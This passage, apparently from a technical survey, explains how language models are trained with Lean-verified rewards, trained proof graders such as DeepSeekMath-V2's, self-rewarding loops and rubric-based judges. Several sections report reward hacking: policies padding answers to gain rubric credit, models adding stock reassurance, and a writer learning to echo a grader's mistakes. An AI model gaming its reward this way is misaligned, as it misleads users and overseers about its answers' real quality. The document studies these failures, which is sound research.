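Another risk of translating a proof is that the translator may repair it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged 2% of its translations of correct steps unfaithful, compared with 18% of its translations of incorrect steps, often because the system had silently corrected a small slip. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives a simple example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x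 − 1)²(x + 1). If a written proof wrongly factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², the translation can still be a correct Lean proof. The Lean proof makes the theorem certain, but the written argument is still wrong, so grading proofs in ordinary language remains a separate task.

### Why training problems can be wrong and targets cannot

AlphaProof's 80 million training statements almost certainly included many mistranslations. These statements could still be useful, because Lean checks a proof against the statement as written. If a translator changes "at least two solutions" to "at least one", the prover gets an easier problem, but its proof of that problem is still correct. If the mistranslated statement is false, the prover can learn from disproving it. Weak unit tests are more harmful, since they can reward an incorrect program.

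This tolerance has limits. A policy learns little from trivial statements, and if many of them had impossible assumptions, it might learn to look for contradictions before trying anything else. Finding a contradiction is a valid way to prove such statements, but this habit would prepare the policy poorly for faithful ones.

When a target problem is formalized incorrectly, a proof of the formal statement doesn't answer the original question. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, report that their system disproved the Poincaré conjecture as stated in *Formal Conjectures*. The actual conjecture was proved in the early 2000s, but the formal version lacked an assumption. Benchmarks contain similar errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in a widely used test set, along with oversimplified ones for which a prover still gets full credit.

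Sometimes the person who posed a problem has to be asked what it means. A DeepMind agent solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent later proved that a counterexample settled the intended question.

### Open provers trained on Lean's verdict

Several research groups built open provers in 2025, each using Lean's verdict in training in a different way.

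*Goedel-Prover* (2025) started from 928,000 problems in ordinary language. Two models trained by the team translated them, producing at least one valid Lean statement for 883,000 of the problems. The prover tried to prove these statements, and the team repeatedly retrained it to imitate the growing collection of correct proofs. Only Lean was used to check the proofs, and nobody had to write any for these problems, but the method was repeated imitation rather than reinforcement learning with a reward.

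*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trained a model with GRPO and rewarded it only when Lean accepted the entire proof. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) showed the model Lean's verdict so that it could correct its proof, and found that a reward based only on success or failure was sufficient. In both cases the reward came from Lean alone, but reinforcement learning started from a model already fine-tuned on examples.

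*ProofOptimizer* (2025) trained a model to shorten proofs without human demonstrations. If Lean accepts the new proof, the reward is the fraction by which the proof got shorter. Cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 60 earns 0.4, and an invalid or longer proof earns nothing. Since Lean guarantees correctness, a second program can measure another quality, such as length, with little risk that the policy will sacrifice correctness for it.

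None of these provers needed a human-labelled reward model, but all of them depended on Lean and existing mathematics. *Goedel-Prover* shows that automatic translation can turn problems written in ordinary language into a large training set.

### General models with Lean as a tool

In 2026 the best results came from general-purpose language models that use Lean while they work. AlphaProof Nexus, built by Tsoukalas and colleagues, combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean, an evolutionary search and, as an optional tool, AlphaProof. It solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, for a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A simpler version, in which Gemini wrote proofs and revised them after reading Lean's errors, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest. AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none of them.

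The system h1 is another simple loop. A model edits a Lean file, reads the errors and submits a proof, which a separate program checks against the original statement. If the check fails, the model summarises its progress and tries again. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American undergraduate competition. The other two have no solution. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad and eight that *Formal Conjectures* had listed as open. On a set of 100 problems that had already been solved, the cheap open model DeepSeek V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's score of 50, at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 each.

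These results provide less evidence than AlphaProof's about the checker as a training reward. Lean guided the models' work and filtered the results, but the models' weights did not change, and their mathematical ability came from earlier training that was not confined to Lean. Feedback makes a large difference even without changes to the weights. In one comparison, *Formal Conjectures* reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 38.6% of the same 100 problems without tools and 68% with Lean and other tools.

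People now check the formal statements instead of the proofs. After each Erdős solution, experts on DeepMind's team confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original problem. For the number sequences, Gemini wrote the statements, and the agent first had to prove that each definition produced the right opening terms. People still reviewed Gemini's statements before counting the 44 successes. Checking statements takes much less work than checking proofs, since a statement may be a few lines long, while one of h1's accepted proofs ran to 7,124 lines.

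Settling a problem's formal statement before anyone has a proof also helps. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in 2026, *Formal Conjectures* already contained a statement of the problem, and a formal proof based on that statement confirmed the result. OpenAI also used the collection's existing statement for its Lean proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids.

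A problem can't be stated formally without the right definitions. To state its problems, *Formal Conjectures* needed 251 files of definitions and supporting results that were not yet in Mathlib. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their agents' successes were concentrated in areas that Mathlib covers well, such as combinatorics and number theory.

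## DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof grader that began with expert scores

Lean can check only proofs written in formal code, and most mathematics is still written in ordinary language. To reward proofs in ordinary language, developers need a grader that can read them. In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that learned to write such proofs from a trained grader's scores. Shao, Luo and colleagues explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that the grader's training started with scores from mathematical experts and later continued without them.

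### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer matcher like R1-Zero's can reward faulty reasoning. For example, the primes below 20 add up to 77, but a solution that leaves out 2 and 7 and counts 9 as a prime also gets 77, because the mistakes cancel.

Many problems also have no final answer to check against a reference. If the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, the question already states the conclusion, so a grader can judge only the argument.

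Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs. The models were also poor at checking proofs, often accepting ones with obvious logical flaws. DeepSeek therefore could not simply use an existing reasoning model as the grader.

### Training on expert scores

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. One of its general models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample:

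- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

DeepSeek does not say how many proofs the experts scored.

The grader reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of any faults and ends with a score. Its reward is

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

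If the expert gave a proof a score of 1, the grader gets a reward of 0.5 for predicting 0.5 and no reward for predicting 0. It also gets no reward if its response is in the wrong format.

The grader is a human-labelled reward model like InstructGPT's, but it learned from grades instead of comparisons. It is also a generative reward model, meaning it writes an assessment before giving a score.

### A grader of graders

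This reward has the same weakness as answer matching. Suppose a proof about two odd numbers writes both as 2a + 1. It covers only the case where they are equal, so the expert gives it 0. A grader that also gives 0, but for the false reason that 2a + 1 may be even, still earns full reward.

DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, which it calls a meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify the score. Experts again supplied the training data, scoring analyses 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. An analysis based on an invented error should now earn little or nothing, even if it ends with the right score.

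On proofs that DeepSeek held back from training, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these quality figures, so some of the gain may come from the grader learning to exploit the meta-verifier's errors. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after would have been better evidence.

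Later work supports the concern about invented errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 university-level proofs annotated by experts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its explanation also had to agree with the experts' analysis, its score fell to 55.1%.

Kong and colleagues also trained one grader with a reward based only on its verdict and another with a reward that also depended on its explanation. The grader rewarded for both rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. This suggests that better explanations can lead to better verdicts, an effect DeepSeek did not find, but the test had only 94 proofs. The method also needed more detailed human work, because a model compared each explanation with notes an expert had written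 on the same proof.

### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

DeepSeek next trained a proof writer, starting from the grader's weights. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore rewarded both parts of the response:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assigned score × quality of self-assessment

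The grader supplies the proof score. The accuracy is 1 − |self-assigned score − proof score|, and the quality comes from meta-verification. If the format is correct and the self-assessment has a quality of 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Proof score | Self-assigned score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
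| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and zero if the model rates it as correct. A correct proof still receives about four times the reward of a worthless proof that the model rates accurately.

The self-assessment also lets the model learn from problems it can't solve. If all four proofs in a group score 0 and the model admits this for only one of them, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives that response an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would give one correct answer among three wrong ones.

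The incentive depends on the grader being right. If the grader gives a flawed proof a 1, the proof writer earns 1 for claiming that the proof is correct, but only 0.76 for honestly scoring it 0. The proof writer would then learn to repeat the grader's mistake.

### Labels from repeated checking

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and experts needed more time to label its proofs. DeepSeek first helped them by showing them several of the grader's analyses. It then automated the labelling, on the grounds that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one:

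1. The grader analyses each proof several times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the model reviews that analysis several times, and a majority of the reviews must confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass review, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives review, the label is 1.
5. DeepSeek discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

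Suppose DeepSeek requires two confirmed analyses. If three of eight analyses give a proof a score of 0 and reviewers confirm two of the three, the proof's label is 0. If they confirm only one, the proof is unresolved. DeepSeek does not publish the numbers it used.

Repeating an analysis helps most when the errors are independent. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a subtle flaw, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the grader makes the same mathematical error in every analysis, all 64 may miss the flaw.

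In the last two training iterations, DeepSeek replaced human annotation entirely with automatic labels, so it presumably discarded the unresolved proofs. That would have removed some of the most useful cases for training the grader. DeepSeek reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in its quality checks, but gives no figure.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *ProofVerifier*. Three language models gave each proof a total of five verdicts, and the team kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. People then checked samples from 30 groups of proofs, each group with its own source of problems, prompting method and model. They rejected 12 groups because the unanimous verdicts disagreed with human judgements too often. In the other 18, agreement averaged 94.3%. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours for labelling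 the whole set of about 20,000 proofs by hand. Voting therefore saved most of the labour, but the team still needed the human checks to know which groups to discard.

### Competition results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 writes 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times, and revises the best ones using the analyses from those checks. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks or it reaches 16 rounds.

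With this search, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, the undergraduate competition behind PutnamBench. The best human score that year was 90. DeepSeek had mathematical experts, rather than the contests' official graders, assess the final proofs. On problems the model did not fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

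DeepSeek also reports that DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems with a single attempt at each proof. This is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own grader scored the proofs, and the model had been trained to get high scores from that grader.

NVIDIA later entered the 2026 IMO with a system of similar design, based on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*). Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal threshold. In reinforcement learning, the team largely followed DeepSeek's reward but left out the part for self-assessment, so that part is not essential for writing strong proofs.

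### How often proof graders are wrong

During its search, NVIDIA's system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgements, eight from each of two models. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, many of them hard to judge, using a jury of three other companies' models as the reference. The rule accepted only 2 of about 177 wrong proofs, but also only 23 of about 123 correct ones. Requiring full marks in 14 judgements instead of 16 would have added roughly as many wrong proofs as correct ones.

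Such strictness works well in a search, where a rejected proof can still be revised or submitted later. It would work less well in training, as would unit tests that reject most correct programs.

When the team added a third model, the two wrong proofs received full marks in all 24 judgements. One had only a minor fault, but the other deserved no points, and a counterexample refutes its answer. At the IMO, NVIDIA's graders and the jury gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Since the jury can make the same mistakes as the graders, the measured rate of wrong acceptances may be too low.

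General-purpose models make more errors when they grade without such strict voting. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of invalid ones. Nearly all of its wrong rejections came from treating harmless omissions or notation choices as errors. On a smaller test set, a grader trained on about 2,000 expert annotations accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. That grader also used eight unanimous votes, so expert training accounts for only part of its lead.

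In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) identified two common ways in which models accept flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeats the faulty reasoning and endorses it. Other times it fills in a missing step and overlooks the gap. One of the team's prompts uses this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. Combining several such prompts raised one small model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs) from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, without further training.

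Expert labels do not guarantee that a grader learns mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) examined a public set of proofs with human labels that were an estimated 90.4% accurate. A crude rule reached 65% accuracy, better than GPT-4.1. The rule rejected every proof about triangles and accepted other proofs only if they contained a row of hyphens, which OpenAI's reasoning models often used to separate sections.

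The team then trained a grader on this collection. On a separate set of contest proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. On problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect the grader mainly learned to recognise poorly presented proofs.

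### Starting without expert scores

DeepSeek used experts to start training both graders and to check the results, but needed them much less to extend the grader to harder proofs. It did not try training without expert scores, so the DeepSeekMath-V2 results do not show that those scores were necessary. Several systems from 2026 began without collecting expert scores.

One option is to use an existing model's judgements. NVIDIA's fine-tuning data included 236,360 gradings of proofs and 52,016 reviews of gradings, all by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs, using 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then applied reinforcement learning, using rubrics written by Gemini 3 Pro and scores from a small open model. Reinforcement learning raised the proof-writing model's score from 33.3% to 44.9% on one benchmark, but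 only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another. These projects used no new expert scores for training, but they may have benefited indirectly from those DeepSeek had already collected.

Lean offers a more independent source of labels. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence had a matching line of Lean code. The models did not see Lean's response, so they could not correct their mistakes. In the earlier theorem about odd numbers, the sentence "half of the sum is a + b" would come with a line that Lean rejects. The team labelled the first failed step and every step after it incorrect, and used a second model call to try to filter out failures caused only by the code.

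This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human annotation. The labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound.

Even so, a 4-billion-parameter grader trained on these labels reached 66.4% balanced accuracy on human-graded olympiad proofs. The same model reached 57.0% when trained instead on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, and 53.8% without training on either set of labels. But PRM800K covers short solutions with final answers, so the comparison doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than expert scores of proofs. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4% without training for the task.

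Even the projects that trained without new expert scores used human judgements to check their results. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues relied on the human grades in existing benchmarks. An experienced evaluator read a sample of proofs for Qu and colleagues and found no clear reward hacking, but judged one solution wrong although the automatic grader had scored it much higher. For the 2026 USAMO, an American olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) made significant manual revisions to most of the rubrics, then used three models as a jury, and finally reviewed every solution by hand.

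## One model as writer and judge, from Self-Rewarding Language Models to DeepSeek-V4

Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, but there is no such standard for advice or creative writing. Two good answers to "What should I do about a sprained ankle?" may differ in content, order and tone, and a program can't verify which is better. Developers first relied on human preferences for such tasks, and DeepSeek still needed a reward model for them when it trained R1. Since 2022, developers have also used language models as judges, and some now have the model in training judge its own answers.

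### Principles in place of harmlessness labels

Training on a model's preferences began with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed to make an assistant harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced those labels with the judgments of a model applying 16 short principles. Under one principle, the model chooses the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

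An assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Anthropic fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. The resulting model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another language model used one of the principles to choose the less harmful answer. Anthropic then applied ordinary RLHF, with these choices as the labels.

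The labels were probabilities rather than a single choice of answer. If the judge gave answer A a 70% chance of being the less harmful, the reward model learned to predict 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that means a score gap of about 0.85. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target gap below about 0.41.

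People still did much of the work. The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Crowdworkers had also written 42,496 of the provocative prompts.

Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair to the human labels, which came from a period when workers often rewarded evasive answers. The workers who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from better instructions rather than a better judge. But this is also an argument for written principles, since rewriting a sentence takes far less work than collecting new labels.

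The method did not prevent reward hacking. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

### Three iterations of self-scoring

Anthropic's reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University used one model as both writer and judge, so that the judge could improve along with the writer. They started with Llama 2 70B, one of Meta's open models.

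The first iteration used data from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with answers that people had written and ranked. The team fine-tuned the model on 3,200 of the top-ranked answers to teach it to write, and on 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the assessments in those examples, and the team kept the ones whose scores agreed with the human rankings.

Each later iteration went as follows:

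1. A language model writes new prompts modelled on the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times on a scale of 0 to 5, and the team averages the scores. The instructions describe what earns each point, from basic relevance up to expert knowledge with nothing superfluous.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair. If the scores are equal, the team discards the pair.
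5. The model trains on the pairs, and the result is the model for the next iteration.

If four answers about the sprained ankle have average scores of 3.0, 4.3, 2.7 and 4.0, the model trains only on the pair that scored 4.3 and 2.7.

For the last step, the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. It minimises the loss

−log sigmoid(β [log(π(chosen) / π_old(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_old(rejected))])

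where π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π_old is the probability it gave before this round of training, and β is a constant, here 0.1. This is the loss of an ordinary reward model, except that an answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. At the start nothing has changed and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer becomes ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49.

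| Iteration | New training data | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human answers and rankings | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 3,964 self-scored pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 6,942 self-scored pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues point out that length may have influenced GPT-4's verdicts. As a check, they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written them. They also favoured the later iterations, although the sample was small.

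The judge improved much less than the writer. A model fine-tuned only on the human answers agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the 1,630 judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, while the two iterations of self-scoring together added 3.0, so most of the judge's improvement came from human rankings. The wording of the scoring instructions also mattered. With a multiple-choice version of the scale, the model fine-tuned only on the human answers agreed with human rankings 26.6% of the time, down from 65.1%.

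The loop also relied on two other models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared versions of the policy during training so that the team could decide when to stop.

The model improved least in subjects where answers are easiest to check. Between the first and third iterations, its score for maths, code and reasoning on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while its score for the remaining subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Its accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods generally do poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge individual steps.

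Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They expected the improvement to level off, had not tested the model's safety, and left open whether reward hacking could occur. A later survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), notes that most work of this kind improves the answers and neglects the judge, and that model judges can favour models similar to themselves. This is a particular problem when the writer and the judge are the same model, because the judge may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

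### A theory about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version of the method mathematically. In their version the model doesn't write an assessment. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(y) = log π(y | x)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives that answer. Training on this reward makes probable answers more probable. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The leading answer rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three. This happens whether or not the leading answer is any good.

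Fu and colleagues describe the starting model by a number κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. In the example κ₀ is 2, but it can be much larger when answers are long. If the most likely answers have 100 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 90%, each answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so κ₀ is about 38,000. The researchers prove that when κ₀ is comparable to the number of training samples, there are cases in which no single round of training is reliable.

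Their main theorem concerns repeated rounds. After T rounds with n samples each, consider the share of prompts for which the model still gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, this share is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer for any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap, on a logarithmic scale, between the probabilities of the most likely answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are above zero and that the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal result of each update.

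The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start. Their definitions support a weaker conclusion. Because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ is at most 1/c. The 1/√c term, which doesn't shrink with further rounds, is therefore at least as large as the κ₀ term was at the start, so all the later rounds together can at most halve the bound.

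The theorem also covers only when a model becomes confident in its most likely answer, not whether that answer is correct or good. It therefore explains little about the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose judge could draw on written criteria and human rankings that added information missing from the model's own probabilities.

### DeepSeek-V4 as its own reward model

DeepSeek later used one model as writer and judge on a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them.

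DeepSeek used rules and test cases to provide the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it gave up scalar reward models, which output a single number and usually need extensive human annotation. It instead collected tasks with rubrics and used the policy itself as a generative reward model to assess each attempt. The same weights might write advice about an ankle and then, in a separate role, assess how well the advice fits the rubric.

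DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to the model's judging, so that it improved at writing and judging together. DeepSeekMath-V2 had already started its proof writer from the weights of a trained grader, but V4 extends this combination of writer and judge to tasks without correct answers. DeepSeek expects the model's reasoning ability to make its judgements more robust, and reports that the method needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

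That phrase still implies some human annotation. DeepSeek doesn't say how much it used, what the annotators labelled, who wrote the rubrics or how it calculates the reward for judging. V4 is therefore evidence that DeepSeek, a leading developer, no longer considers a large set of human comparisons necessary for general tasks, though it evidently still found some human scoring worth paying for.

There is also little evidence of how much the new design contributed. DeepSeek claims superior performance, but its account of the training and its main benchmark results include no ablation, meaning a run that changes only this part of the method. It would have been useful to compare the design with a scalar reward model, with a separate judge, and with a version that used no human annotations.

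The finished model, V4-Pro, did well in DeepSeek's writing tests. It won 62.7% of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday Chinese writing tasks and lost 34.1%. In creative writing, it won 77.5% of the quality comparisons, although Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the hardest prompts. But V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as R1's base model and learned from more than twice as much text, so we can't tell from these results how much the reward design helped.

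These results don't address one risk of sharing weights between writer and judge. If the reward rises during training, the answers may have improved or the judging may have become more lenient. A fixed judge can still score bad answers highly, but its standard doesn't change during training. Training the judge on human annotations should limit the drift if the annotated answers resemble what the policy currently writes.

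*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, gives more detail about how a judge of this kind learns, although its judge was separate from the policy. The researchers had several leading models score answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time, and used the median score as the label. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the labels. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. Training it to imitate the leading models' assessments gave 94.3%, so reinforcement learning added less than a percentage point. Because the labels came from other models, the 95.0% doesn't measure how often people would have agreed with the judge.

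### Who writes the rubrics

A rubric turns one vague question about quality into several narrower ones. Most systems give each criterion a weight, have a judge decide whether the answer meets it, and use the weighted share as the reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A rubric for the question about the ankle might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
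|---|---|
| Explains when to see a doctor | 4 |
| Explains how to reduce swelling | 3 |
| Advises rest | 1 |
| Uses clear language | 1 |
| Is well organised | 1 |

A clear, tidy answer that covers only swelling would score 5 out of 10, or 0.5. This score comes with reasons a developer can inspect, unlike the single number from a scalar reward model.

Writing good criteria takes expertise. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Training requires many more rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used training sets with about 32,000 medical and science prompts. A sample of 500 prompts had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 each. At that rate, the full sets would have more than 800,000. The rubrics came from RubricHub, which generates them automatically from reference answers. Yu and colleagues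 had several leading models propose criteria and then merged the proposals. Human judgement enters such rubrics mainly through the models' training and the material they work from.

Explicit criteria can also make better use of human feedback. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues take comments that people have written about answers and extract principles with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". They then train a reward model to decide whether an answer satisfies a given principle. With the same amount of data, such reward models can outperform Bradley-Terry models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, trained with this method, matched or exceeded DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on three benchmarks of general helpfulness.

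This work, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026, still relies on human feedback, as does the Qwen Team's training on engineers' reactions to a coding assistant. DeepSeek reduced human annotation to a minimum it did not specify, while Wang and colleagues kept using human feedback and tried to learn more from each comment.

A program can check some criteria without a judge. In the Huawei system, it could check about 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a position in an image, and the program compares it with the reference. The language model doesn't see the reference, because it might copy the correct value from there instead of reading the answer.

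To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues wrote answers designed to earn undeserved credit. The judge wrongly marked criteria as met 18.0% of the time with the program's help and 21.2% without it. For answers that gave reasoning but no conclusion, the rates were 11.5% and 15.1%. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about the same with or without the program, so testing only those answers would not have shown the difference.

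The rubrics also improved the policy somewhat. The untrained model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks. Training on verifiable final answers alone raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the dataset, and training with rubrics raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. The team chose the best version from each run by its average on these same benchmarks, so all the trained scores are probably a little high. Most of these tasks have a correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as giving advice or writing stories.

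### Higher scores and worse answers

A judge's verdict reflects more than the quality of the answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models it as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias may favour long answers, flattery, or assurances that the answer is correct. Reward hacking raises the bias term without raising true quality. Researchers can estimate true quality with a stronger judge that is not used in training, like the gold model of Gao and colleagues.

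Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubrics, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they checked how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected the credit the model had newly gained on the rubrics' criteria. With the weak judge, the share of new credit rejected on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

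The weak judge had looked much better before training, when it wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria on the untrained model's answers. As with the faulty arithmetic verifiers of Egashira and colleagues, the initial error rate poorly predicted what happened in training.

The judges made three ordinary kinds of error. In 36.0% of the errors, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required warnings. In 34.6%, it credited the answer with stating something it had only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, but the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

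A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the three panel models used the rubrics to compare answers to medical prompts, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

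Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that an answer meets by including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true, or that forbid something. A rubric can easily require an answer about a sprained ankle to mention swelling, but it can't list every false or irrelevant remark the answer should avoid. A policy can therefore gain by adding material, and it loses little if some of it is wrong. This explanation rests on correlations, since the researchers did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

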